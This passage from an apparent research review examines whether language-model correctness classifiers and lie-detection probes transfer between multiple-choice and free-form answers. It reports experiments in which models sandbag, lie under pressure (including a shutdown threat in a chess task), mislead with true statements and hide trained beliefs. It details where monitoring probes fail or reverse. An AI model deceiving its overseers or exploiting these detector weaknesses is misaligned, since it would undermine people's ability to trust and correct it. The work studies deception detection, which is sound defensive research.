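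Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six datasets and used the default threshold to accept or reject answers from the seventh. On average, the probes accepted 34% of the wrong answers and 52% of the right ones, but in a fifth of the cases they accepted at least 69% of the wrong answers. Changing the threshold cannot correct a score that ranks the new answers badly. A more cautious way of setting it reduced the average share of wrong answers accepted to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of the right ones.

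Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained probes on simple true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventors, then tested them on MMLU (multiple-choice) and TriviaQA (short free-form answers). They report that the probes generalized to question answering. If one probe works on both formats, the formats must share some signal of truth.

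Poulis and colleagues describe the same results as weaker on the question-answering benchmarks than on logical variations of the training statements. For those variations, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, a low bar for a detector. Bao and colleagues also paired the correct option with one incorrect option from the exam for MMLU, but sampled 20 of the model's own answers per question for TriviaQA. A difference between the two tests could therefore come from the source of the answers as easily as from the format.

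Their most encouraging finding is that probes transferred better in a more capable model. They trained probes on positive statements and tested them on negative ones, such as sentences containing "not". The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model. Most transfer experiments use models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so they may underestimate how well probes would transfer in today's much stronger models.

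Poulis and colleagues show that a probe's performance also depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on simple positive statements was nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind but had an AUROC of about 0 on negative ones, ranking almost every false statement above every true one. The probe had apparently learned to detect whether a statement resembled a true, positive one. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. A researcher who tested only positive statements would have had no reason to prefer a later layer.

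Difficulty mattered even when the subject and wording stayed similar. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of 0.57 on statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the information was available, but training on the simpler task did not teach the probe to find it. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of sentence length, because longer lists also make longer sentences. Free-form answers often involve more steps than picking an option, so a detector could lose accuracy on them for this reason too.

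### Cues in the questions and the wording

A classifier can also do well by recognizing the question's topic instead of assessing the answer. For example, if a model gets most chemistry questions wrong and most geography questions right, the classifier can give chemistry answers higher error scores.

Kapoor and colleagues measured how well a classifier could do using only this shortcut. They replaced each of the model's answers with an incorrect option but kept the question and the original answer's grade, so the only useful pattern left was between questions and grades. A tuned classifier trained on this data did about as well as the frozen probe trained on the real answers, but much worse than a tuned classifier trained on the real answers.

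They also trained classifiers on sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text produced by a separate, general-purpose model. On free-form MMLU, these did about as well as the frozen probe, so matching the probe's performance there didn't require access to the language model's internal state. A classifier that relies on the topic may still work when the format changes, since hard topics tend to stay hard, but it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. It would also be of little use on a long answer about a single subject.

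Wording can also matter. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos, rearranging the words into an unusual order or translating them into French and Spanish. It also turned MMLU questions into statements by joining each question to one of its options. Across ten models and more than 2,000 probes, true and false statements became harder to separate as the text became less predictable to the model. Of the four datasets, separability fell most on MMLU, and it fell even on questions that the model answered correctly.

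Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for each altered version of the text, which the other studies did not do. A mismatch between training and test data therefore cannot fully explain the decline. The activations themselves held less information about truth that these probes could read, so retraining a detector on answers in the new format would not fully solve the problem. Haller and colleagues also found signs that larger Llama models are more sensitive to such changes, which makes Bao and colleagues' results less encouraging.

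This problem may be less serious for free-form answers than for multiple-choice ones. A model's own answer is by construction text to which the model assigns a fairly high probability. In multiple-choice tests, researchers often feed a probe a question paired with an option that the model would never have written, and the resulting text can be much less natural.

### Classifiers that follow the model's own judgement

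A classifier might learn whether the model itself would judge an answer correct, rather than learning the truth or a shortcut. This is hard to detect because a model's judgement of its answers is usually right, so a classifier that tracks this judgement would give most answers similar scores to one that tracks correctness.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated correctness from the model's own judgement by comparing right answers that the model rejects with wrong answers that it accepts. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered each mathematics problem and film question eight times. For questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, Lu picked one of each, asked the model whether it believed each was correct, and kept only the pairs in which it was fairly sure both times. A classifier that tracks correctness should rate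 the rejected right answers higher, while one that tracks the model's judgement should rate the accepted wrong answers higher.

A small calculation shows what to expect. Let *o* be 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let *s* be 1 if the model accepts the answer and −1 if it rejects it. Leaving out noise and any interaction between the two, the activations are

$$\mathbf{x} = \alpha\, o\, \mathbf{u} + \beta\, s\, \mathbf{v}$$

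where **u** and **v** are the directions for correctness and self-judgement, and *α* and *β* are their strengths. Now build a classifier from the difference between accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, the cases in which the model judges correctly. Its direction is 2*α***u** + 2*β***v**. The average score of an accepted error minus that of a rejected right answer is then

$$4\beta^2\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2 - 4\alpha^2\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert^2$$

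If self-judgement has the larger effect on the activations, this is positive and the classifier prefers the errors.

Lu found this preference in practice. In the strictest version of the test, the classifier's direction was the average difference between right and wrong answers, calculated without information about the model's judgement. In all four models, Lu used the direction from mathematics on films and the direction from films on mathematics. In all eight cases, the classifier tended to rate accepted errors above rejected right answers, and the AUROC for this wrong order ranged from 0.57 to 0.87.

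Lu then estimated separate directions for self-judgement and correctness and moved each between mathematics and films. The self-judgement direction ranked the conflicting answers by the model's judgement with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction's AUROC for correctness on the same answers was only 0.17 to 0.44, below chance in every case.

A score below chance is odd for a direction designed to cancel out self-judgement. One possible reason is that yes and no are coarse labels. A model may say yes to both right and wrong answers but accept the right ones more firmly, so the contrast between right and wrong would still contain some self-judgement. If so, the models could have a usable signal of correctness that this method failed to isolate.

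In a final test, Lu applied the directions from these free-form answers to the lettered options of MMLU and a two-option TruthfulQA, without further training. The pattern was the same, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.82 for the self-judgement direction and 0.21 to 0.49 for the correctness direction. This is one of the few experiments to move a classifier from free-form answers to multiple choice, but the questions' subjects also changed, and Lu inserted each letter as the answer instead of letting the model choose.

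Lu deliberately tested the classifiers on answers that the model misjudged with some confidence, and doesn't estimate how common such answers are. These figures therefore don't mean that correctness classifiers are worse than chance in ordinary use. But people most need a detector for these errors, since a model that is uncertain about an answer can usually be made to indicate its uncertainty.

Together with the Gemma results, this makes self-judgement the best-supported account of what carries over between tasks. In both studies, a signal of the model's judgement transferred when a signal of correctness did not. Self-judgement would also explain why the same detector can work well on multiple-choice answers and poorly on free-form ones. If the model judges listed options well and its own free-form answers badly, a classifier that follows its judgement will do the same. Extra cues in the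 training data are a better explanation for one-way transfer. The evidence for entirely separate truth signals is weaker, because it rests partly on similarities between weights that don't reliably predict transfer.

### Which experiments changed only the format

Only Kapoor and colleagues moved a trained correctness classifier between multiple-choice and free-form versions of the same exam, but the grading method changed along with the format.

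| Study | Training material | Test material | Did only the answer format change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | Answers with options, or without | MMLU in the other format | Yes, apart from the grading |
| Obeso and colleagues | Short trivia answers, or long factual accounts | The other kind | No. Both are free text, and the questions and labels differ |
| Kumaran and colleagues | MNLI labels, or trivia answers | The other task | No. The task differs, and the 0.93 is for predicting the model's verdict |
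| Lu | Free-form answers on mathematics and films | Lettered options in MMLU and TruthfulQA | No. The subjects differ, and Lu supplied the letters |
| Bao and colleagues | True and false statements | MMLU options and trivia answers | No. The subjects and the source of the answers differ |
| Azizian and colleagues | Free-text answers from one or more datasets | Free-text answers from another | No. The subject changes and the format stays much the same |
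| Poulis and colleagues | Statements with or without a question in front | The same kind of statement with the other prompt | No. Only the prompt changes |
| Haller and colleagues | Reworded statements | Statements reworded in the same way | No. Only the wording changes, with a new probe each time |

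## Lie detectors moved between formats

If researchers know what a model believes, they can easily define a lie on a multiple-choice exam as picking an option the model believes is false. But a free-form answer can mislead without containing a false sentence. A lie detector trained on exams and applied to free text may therefore have to catch a kind of deception missing from its training data, and also handle the changes that affect correctness classifiers.

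### Deception without a false statement

*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) describes an American perjury case in which a free-form answer was misleading but true. An examiner asked a Mr. Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but he had also had personal accounts, and the reply suggested that he hadn't. If the examiner had made him choose between "yes" and "no", he would have had to admit to having had an account or lie.

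Free-form answers can also mislead through omission and emphasis. Suppose a model summarizes a drug trial, spends four sentences on the benefits and leaves out a death. If every sentence is true, a detector that checks claims one at a time will find no false claim to flag.

Berger tested whether models can mislead without saying anything false and whether probes can detect it. The test has 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie, and a misleading answer that isn't false. For a question about what hippopotamuses eat, the misleading answer is about the prey of African predators. After seeing two examples, Gemma 2 9B picked the misleading answer 74 times, Llama 3.1 8B 67 times, and Mistral 7B only 22 times.

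Berger then trained truth probes on about 6,200 true and false statements and ran them on all three answers to each question. One version of the probe learned from bare statements and read bare answers. The other learned from the same statements placed after a question, as in a conversation, and read the answers in the same form. The table gives the share of answers that each probe flagged:

| Model and probe | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
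|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, bare statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama, dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma, bare statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma, dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral, bare statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral, dialogue | 65% | 82% | 19% |

With bare statements, the probes detected about four in five lies but only about half of the misleading answers. They may have detected that half by responding to odd wording, since a probe that never sees the question can't detect that a remark about predators is evasive. Dialogue training helped in all three models, and it also reduced false alarms on honest answers. The Mistral probe's results differed from the others, but they don't mean much because it classified only 61% of ordinary test statements correctly.

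This is evidence of a blind spot, but the setting is close to multiple choice. Berger wrote the misleading answers by hand, each one sentence long, and the models only had to select them from a list. A model writing its own paragraphs could mislead by leaving things out, which this experiment doesn't test.

Researchers also disagree about whether such answers are lies. Ren and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if it contradicts the model's belief. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, gave their grader a list of types of lies that includes omissions, half-truths and technically true but misleading statements. The definition matters little when the answer is a multiple-choice letter, but in free text it can change which answers a detector should flag.

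### Probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions

The most widely tested lie probes come from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) paired simple factual statements with instructions telling Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that the statement is the same under both instructions and that the training data leave out the last five tokens. The probe can therefore learn only how the instruction affects the activations, not whether the statement turns out to be true.

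Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained another probe on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. At test time, a reply's score is the average over its tokens. They used four tests:

| Test | What the model does | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Answers in a simple scenario that gives it an opportunity to lie | Free text |
| Insider trading, report | Acts as a trader and reports, honestly or not, why it made a trade | Free text |
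| Insider trading, confirm | Says whether it used inside information, after hiding this earlier | Free text |
| Sandbagging | Deliberately does badly on some exam questions and answers others normally | Multiple choice |

The reported AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. These results appear to include a successful transfer from free text to multiple choice, since the training data contained no exam questions.

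The probe's recall was less reliable than its AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold. The published recall was at least 96% at a threshold meant to cause false alarms on 1% of ordinary chatbot replies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe and could match that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a reply by its average score. When they set the threshold from whole replies, recall fell to 73.2%.

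Cooney and colleagues also tested the probe on newer models, using only free text. When prompts told models to lie about trivia, detection tended to be better on more capable models, across 31 models with up to a trillion parameters. The probe did much worse on models that the researchers had trained to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female. Its median AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, close to the 0.50 that guessing gives. The probe could still rank the answers to some extent, but its threshold was almost useless, even though the answer format had not changed.

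### A reversed ranking on exam answers

In August 2026, a researcher published an attempt to replicate Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' results on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The researcher reused the replies written by Llama 3.3 70B, ran them through each small model, and averaged the activations over each whole reply. The probes had an average AUROC of about 0.9 on new replies from their training dataset, but 0.468 across 30 tests on a different dataset.

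The probes trained on free-form role-play did worst on the multiple-choice sandbagging answers. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.157 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.273 for Gemma 2 9B. An AUROC of 0.157 means that the probe gave the honest answer a higher deception score than the deceptive one in about 84% of honest-deceptive pairs. Reversing the scores would give AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.84, but nobody would know to reverse them without labeled answers in the new format.

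The dataset changed along with the format, so the format alone may not explain the results. The sandbagging questions come from MMLU and from WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Only 21 of the deceptive answers were to MMLU questions and only 29 of the honest ones were to WMDP questions, so knowing which exam a question came from is enough to get an AUROC of 0.946. This probably helps explain why even a 1-billion-parameter model's probe reached 0.99 or more when it was trained and tested on sandbagging. A probe could also rank these answers badly because of how it reacts to biology or chemistry.

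Using replies written by a larger model creates another problem. A small model may not be able to identify a wrong answer to a hard question, so its activations may contain no sign of a lie when it reads one. The 70-billion-parameter model that wrote the replies had given good results on the same test. The replication recalculated those results from the published scores but did not run the large model again.

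Two other studies of small models found poor transfer without such a strong reversal. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also moved a probe from role-play to sandbagging on Llama 3.1 8B and got an AUROC of 0.606, compared with 0.157 in the replication. They read a layer nearer the middle of the model than the replication did, rescaled the activations and used different labels. The direction of the ranking evidently depends on these choices as well as on the format.

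Natarajan and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B write its own replies and tested them with the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions. The probe scored 0.518 on sandbagging, about chance. Its lowest score was 0.374 on MASK, where prompts push models to deny facts they can otherwise state correctly. MASK replies are free text, so a probe can rank lies as less deceptive than honest answers even without answer options.

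The reversed ranking is also less useful to anyone who validates a detector on exams, because it comes from probes moved from free text to multiple choice. The replication tested the opposite direction too, and the average of 0.468 includes those tests. As with correctness classifiers, a result in one direction is weak evidence about the other.

### Which tokens enter the average

A sandbagging reply contains some reasoning and then a chosen option. If a share *q* of its tokens belongs to the answer, a linear probe's average score for the whole reply is

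$$s = (1-q)\,s_{\text{reasoning}} + q\,s_{\text{answer}}$$

Suppose that a reply has 96 tokens of reasoning and 4 tokens of answer, and that the probe gives these invented scores:

| Reply | Reasoning | Answer | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Honest | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

The probe ranks the answers correctly by a wide margin, but it ranks the whole replies in the wrong order because the reasoning makes up 96% of the average. This problem can't occur when the reply is only a multiple-choice letter.

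A follow-up in September 2026 tested whether the reversed ranking depended on the choice of tokens. It used Llama 3.2 3B and 912 sandbagging replies, with one probe for the average over the whole reply and another for the average over the last four tokens. It also replaced each reply with "After considering the question, my answer is" followed by the selected answer.

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original reply | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
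|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same rewording helped one probe and hurt the other by almost as much. The two changes differ by 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.45). A later correction to the formatting of some of the follow-up's training replies left the difference at 0.395.

Scoring the original replies on their last four tokens changed a strongly reversed ranking into one slightly better than chance. This is consistent with the reasoning, rather than the answer, causing the reversal. But both probes still ranked the answers in the wrong order with the fixed sentence, which contains no reasoning, so something in the question or the selected answer must also have contributed. Removing only the reply's formatting tags had not helped in earlier tests, and the fixed sentence made almost no difference to whole-reply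 averages on Gemma 2 9B.

The fixed sentence removed the reasoning that had been used to decide whether each answer was deceptive, so it changed more than the format. "My answer is B" doesn't express an intention to deceive. The experiment shows that the effect of a format can depend on which tokens a probe reads, but it doesn't show that format caused the original reversal.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, training facts, layers and token selections, and found that token selection hardly affected performance. It explained only 0.6% of the variation, while the instructions explained 70.6%. However, they measured this on three datasets that did not include sandbagging. Token selection can still matter a great deal when the answer is a tiny part of the reply.

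The position of a lie also affects detection in ordinary conversations. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) turned about 5,200 true and false statements into short conversations that ended with the model making the statement, and into longer versions that continued after it. The probes read only the last token. Probes trained on bare statements worked well on the short conversations but poorly on the longer ones, in both of the 8-billion-parameter models tested. Training on short conversations instead did not solve the problem.

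Results were much better when every conversation ended with the same request for the model to consider whether the conversation contained a lie. An irrelevant request to count letters also helped somewhat, so part of the benefit came from giving the probe a standard place to read, and part from directing the model's attention to the lie.

All of these conversations were prewritten. The researchers also subtracted the average activation for each format and topic before training and testing. This removes shifts that would otherwise make a threshold unreliable, so the results are evidence about the probe's direction but are little evidence of how often it would raise an alarm.

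### Cues that accompany lying

A probe may also learn something that usually accompanies lying. When a model plays a flat-earther, for example, its false answers fit the role, and it isn't obvious whether they are lies. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts them as lies if they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Three models answered factual questions in a short sentence that implied yes or no, once as themselves and once as one of 15 characters, such as a medieval physician.

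When each answer followed the instruction that had produced it, most earlier probes separated the honest answers from the false ones. But the instruction alone was enough to do that. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the character's instruction. In another test, they set up a conflict between correctness and obedience. They asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

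| Probe's training data | Separate instructions | Same instruction | Correctness against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false statements, bare | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
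| Chat statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The two probes trained on the same statements allow an unusually direct comparison of formats. One was trained on the statements as bare text and had an AUROC of 0.63 on free-form replies. The other, which was trained on the statements in the assistant's part of a chat and read the token that ends the assistant's turn, reached 0.90.

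For the last probe in the table, von Klinski and colleagues added yes/no questions to the training data, with an instruction to give the wrong answer. They included both the obedient wrong answer and the disobedient right one, so obedience no longer predicted whether an answer was true. They had designed this probe to resist the cues in their tests, so its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising and less impressive than its 0.98 on the characters' answers.

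That result is also among the more encouraging signs for training on closed questions, because a third of the material consisted of forced yes/no answers and the probe worked on free sentences. But each sentence made one claim and had to imply yes or no, which is very different from a page of advice. There are probably other misleading cues too. With Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of the researchers' tests for specific cues almost perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's instruction.

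### Lies told under pressure

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested lies in the form of exam answers. They asked a model science and mathematics questions from MMLU, then asked again with a message from a user who claimed expertise and proposed an answer. When the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a sycophantic lie. They compared these cases with ones where the model kept its original answer.

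They also used true and false statements of five kinds, covering definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one kind of statement generally worked on the others, but their AUROC on sycophantic exam answers was only about 0.55. Probes trained on the sycophantic answers also failed on the statements. This second result is the relevant one for detectors validated on exams, but the kind of lie changed along with the format, and the statements were not the model's own answers.

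Format doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the probes worked better on the raw model, before chatbot training. Probes trained on all but the ethical statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the raw model and 0.62 in the chatbot. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.74 and 0.59. The difference between statements and exam answers was the same for the raw models and the chatbots, so chatbot training must have made the transfer harder in some other way.

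In work published by Anthropic, Hopkins and colleagues collected lies that models told under pressure in 12 settings. They first asked a neutral question to find out what a model believed, then asked again with an incentive to lie. In a chess puzzle, for example, the model had to choose between two listed moves, under a system prompt that threatened to shut it down if it played too well. Other settings called for free text, such as a spokesperson's reply about a product recall. Some mixed the two formats. In one, a star next to a wrong option led the model to choose it, and the model then lied in its written explanation by inventing another reason for the choice.

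The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. Training on more varied lies did not help. Detectors transferred better between settings that looked alike on the surface. For example, a detector trained on models falsely denying that they could handle text-based pictures also worked on the chess puzzles, where models pretended to lack an ability too. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play, although both often used free text.

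The researchers grouped the settings by the kind of lie, so their results don't isolate the effect of format. The labels are also uncertain. About a quarter changed when GPT-5 reviewed them, and the researchers found even their best labels hard to trust. A detector might score badly on a new kind of lie partly because the grader makes more mistakes on that kind.

A larger model, Qwen3-235B, had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without any fine-tuning when the researchers asked it about the lies. This may make the failures of small models look less important, although some of the transcripts contained an explicit instruction to lie, which reveals the answer to anyone who can read the whole conversation.

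### Recovering an answer the model hides

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, tries to recover the answer a model is hiding. The method is based on a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto instead shows the model the options of a multiple-choice question and looks for the reaction in its activations.

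The probe reads the activations *x* at the last token of each option. On a set of questions that the model knows, Dingeto averages the difference between the correct option and the wrong ones:

$$w = \text{average of}\left(x_{\text{correct}} - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq \text{correct}} x_j\right)$$

Here *k* is the number of options. For a new question, each option's score is *x* · *w*, and the highest-scoring option is the one the model seems to recognize. When eight models were prompted to hide what they knew, the method picked the correct option 70% to 87% of the time. On questions the models didn't know, the rate was 28% to 40%, compared with 25% for guessing.

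Dingeto detects hiding by subtracting the score of the option the model chose from the highest score. A large gap means the model recognized one option but gave another. On MMLU, the gap separated hidden from unknown answers with an AUROC of 0.718 for a model trained to sandbag.

Free-form questions have no list of options, so Dingeto builds one from the model's own answers. The model answers each TriviaQA question many times, in its normal state and under a prompt or trigger that elicits its knowledge. Each distinct answer becomes a candidate, and the probe reads the candidate's last token when it follows the question. For an honest model, the method picked the right candidate 71% of the time, compared with 42% for picking at random and 56% for picking the model's most frequent answer.

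However, the score for hidden answers did not work on free-form answers. A list built from a model's own replies almost always contains some answer that the model recognizes, so the gap no longer separated hidden answers from unknown ones. Dingeto used the highest score instead, which gave an AUROC of 0.776 for a model trained to sandbag on free-form questions.

The free-form figure is higher than the MMLU figure, but the questions and the score both changed, so it doesn't show that hidden answers are easier to find in free text. The free-form result also comes from one model and questions with short factual answers. The text of the candidates contained substantial clues to the hidden answer. A comparison method that didn't look inside the model picked the hidden answer 68% of the time, compared with 74% for the probe. An auditor who doesn't know how to make the model reveal its knowledge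 may never get the right answer onto the list of candidates. Extending the method to a long answer that misleads by omission would be even harder, because there is no obvious set of alternatives to compare.

### One signal of dishonesty or several

The poor transfer of lie detectors has two possible explanations. Models may have a general signal of dishonesty that probes miss because the probes were trained on too narrow a range of data. Or sandbagging, flattery and invented facts may each produce a different signal, so a probe trained on one would mostly miss the others.

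The strongest evidence for a general signal comes from Ying and colleagues. They trained a single linear probe on all their datasets at once, including the multiple-choice sycophancy data, and it did about as well on each dataset as a probe trained on that dataset alone. A detector therefore doesn't need a separate direction for each kind of lie. But they tested the probe only on kinds of lies it had seen in training, and it is easier to find one direction that fits all the known kinds than one that also works on a new kind.

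Yoo and Skapars came closer to testing this. They split the role-play activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and looked for a few that transferred to sandbagging. A probe trained only on role-play labels, using about 14 of these components, reached an AUROC of 0.832 on sandbagging, compared with 0.606 for the ordinary probe and 0.869 for a probe trained on sandbagging itself. So the role-play data contained a signal that worked on exam answers, and the ordinary probe had missed most of it. But the search for components needed labeled sandbagging answers. When a language model chose the components without those labels, from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, the AUROC was only 0.662.

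Natarajan and colleagues argue for specialized probes. They replaced the general instruction to be dishonest with instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, bluffing and concealment. The best probe for each of ten datasets had an average AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.689 for the general probe. That improvement is probably overstated, because they chose the best probe for each dataset using its test results. Many of the 16 probes also gave very similar scores, and the researchers sorted them into four groups. This suggests that the probes detect a small number of signals rather than a separate one for each kind of lie.

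Another argument for separate signals relies on probes' directions. Azizian and colleagues took low cosine similarity between correctness probes as a sign that they use different information. Ying and colleagues show that a different measure of similarity predicts transfer much better:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

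Here *w_A* and *w_B* are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one dimension and 1 in another, and the probes' weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, so they look almost opposite, but their scores have a correlation of 0.83.

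This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. This result makes low cosine similarity much weaker evidence for separate signals. The measure is less useful for predicting transfer in advance, because it needs a second probe trained on labeled answers from the new setting. The 98% figure is also less surprising than it looks, because if the second probe is nearly perfect on the test data, a probe whose scores agree with it must do well too.

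General signals of lying can coexist with signals specific to one dataset. After Ying and colleagues removed the directions that worked across all their datasets, they still found others that worked on one dataset but were close to chance on the rest. As with correctness classifiers, a probe trained on a single kind of lie may rely on either type of signal.

The evidence for a shared signal is fairly good, but the evidence that broader training will find it is mixed. Hopkins and colleagues saw no benefit from variety alone, while von Klinski and colleagues had more success by deliberately breaking the link between truth and obedience. The two studies used different kinds of detector, and von Klinski and colleagues tested only short replies to simple factual questions, so it isn't clear whether their approach would work on the spokesperson or the chess player.

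## How to test and recalibrate a detector for a new format

A high AUROC on exam answers doesn't show whether a lie detector responds to dishonesty or to something peculiar to exam questions. Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that every test score reflects both a trait and the method of measuring it. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods.

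### Two traits in two formats

One of their examples is a 1934 study in which Kelley and Krey measured schoolchildren's honesty, courtesy and other traits with classmates' ratings and a word-association test. The two measures of honesty correlated at only 0.12, but the classmates' ratings of honesty and courtesy correlated at 0.74. The classmates had probably recorded a general impression of each child.

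For detectors, the traits are error and dishonesty, and the methods are answer formats. Suppose a researcher runs an error detector and a lie detector on a model's answers to 400 questions, each answered in both multiple-choice and free-form formats. The two answers to each question should match in correctness and in honesty, because otherwise even a perfect detector would score them differently. Errors and lies should also be unrelated, which means lies must be as common among right answers as among wrong ones. The set must therefore include cases in which the model tries to mislead but gives the right answer by accident.

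These correlations are invented examples of what the researcher might find. The values in parentheses are reliabilities, which come from scoring a reworded version of each question.

| | Error, options | Dishonesty, options | Error, free text | Dishonesty, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Error, options** | (0.90) | | | |
| **Dishonesty, options** | 0.62 | (0.88) | | |
| **Error, free text** | 0.21 | 0.14 | (0.85) | |
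| **Dishonesty, free text** | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.58 | (0.86) |

Under Campbell and Fiske's criteria, the correlations for the same trait in different formats, here 0.21 and 0.18, should be clearly above zero, and with 400 questions they are. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits in different formats (0.14 and 0.12), which they barely are. Finally, they should be higher than the correlations between different traits in the same format, but those are far higher, at 0.62 and 0.58. Another criterion compares the pattern of correlations among traits across formats, but it requires at least three traits.

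These two detectors' scores depend more on format than on trait. Errors and lies are unrelated in this set of questions, so the 0.62 correlation must come from something else that affects both scores when the question has answer options, such as how plausible the wrong options look. With good detectors, the same-trait correlations would be high and the other four close to zero. If the 0.14 and 0.12 correlations were also around 0.6, both detectors would be using a cue present in both formats, such as whether the model obeyed its instructions.

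*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) already recommends such a matrix for checking metrics of generated text, and *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes one in which the methods are ways of changing a prompt, such as paraphrase and translation.

A correlation doesn't change if every free-text score rises by the same amount, so the researcher also has to compare how often each detector raises an alarm. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, made this comparison for probes meant to detect whether a prompt comes from a test or from an ordinary user. The standard probe had learned from exam questions and chatbot requests, so format and purpose always changed together. Another probe also learned from conversational test prompts and from user requests rewritten as exam questions. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

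| Prompt | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four types |
|---|---|---|
| Exam question | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompt | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User request | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User request rewritten as an exam question | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to recognize exam format. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone, without the exam layout, had almost no effect on it. The other probe's success is less conclusive. Its test prompts came from the same four collections as its training prompts, so it may have learned to recognize each collection. The conversational test prompts were also a stand-in, taken from the opening lines of a dialogue dataset.

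### How testing agencies link two exams

The matrix is mainly a check on ranking. Testing agencies have a separate method for putting scores on a common scale, called equating. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, describes it as an adjustment for unintended differences in difficulty between versions of the same test. The simplest kind matches the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of version X to those of version Y:

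$$y = \mu_Y + \frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}\,(x - \mu_X)$$

If X has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and Y has a mean of 64 and a standard deviation of 8, then a score of 70 on X corresponds to 72 on Y.

This works if similar groups take both versions. If this year's examinees are weaker than last year's, their lower scores don't mean the test was harder. Agencies therefore include some of the same questions in both versions. These anchor items show how much the groups differ in ability, and the agency attributes the rest of the score difference to the test. Moses reports a long-standing recommendation that the anchor have at least 20 items or 20% of the test's items, and says it should represent the whole test.

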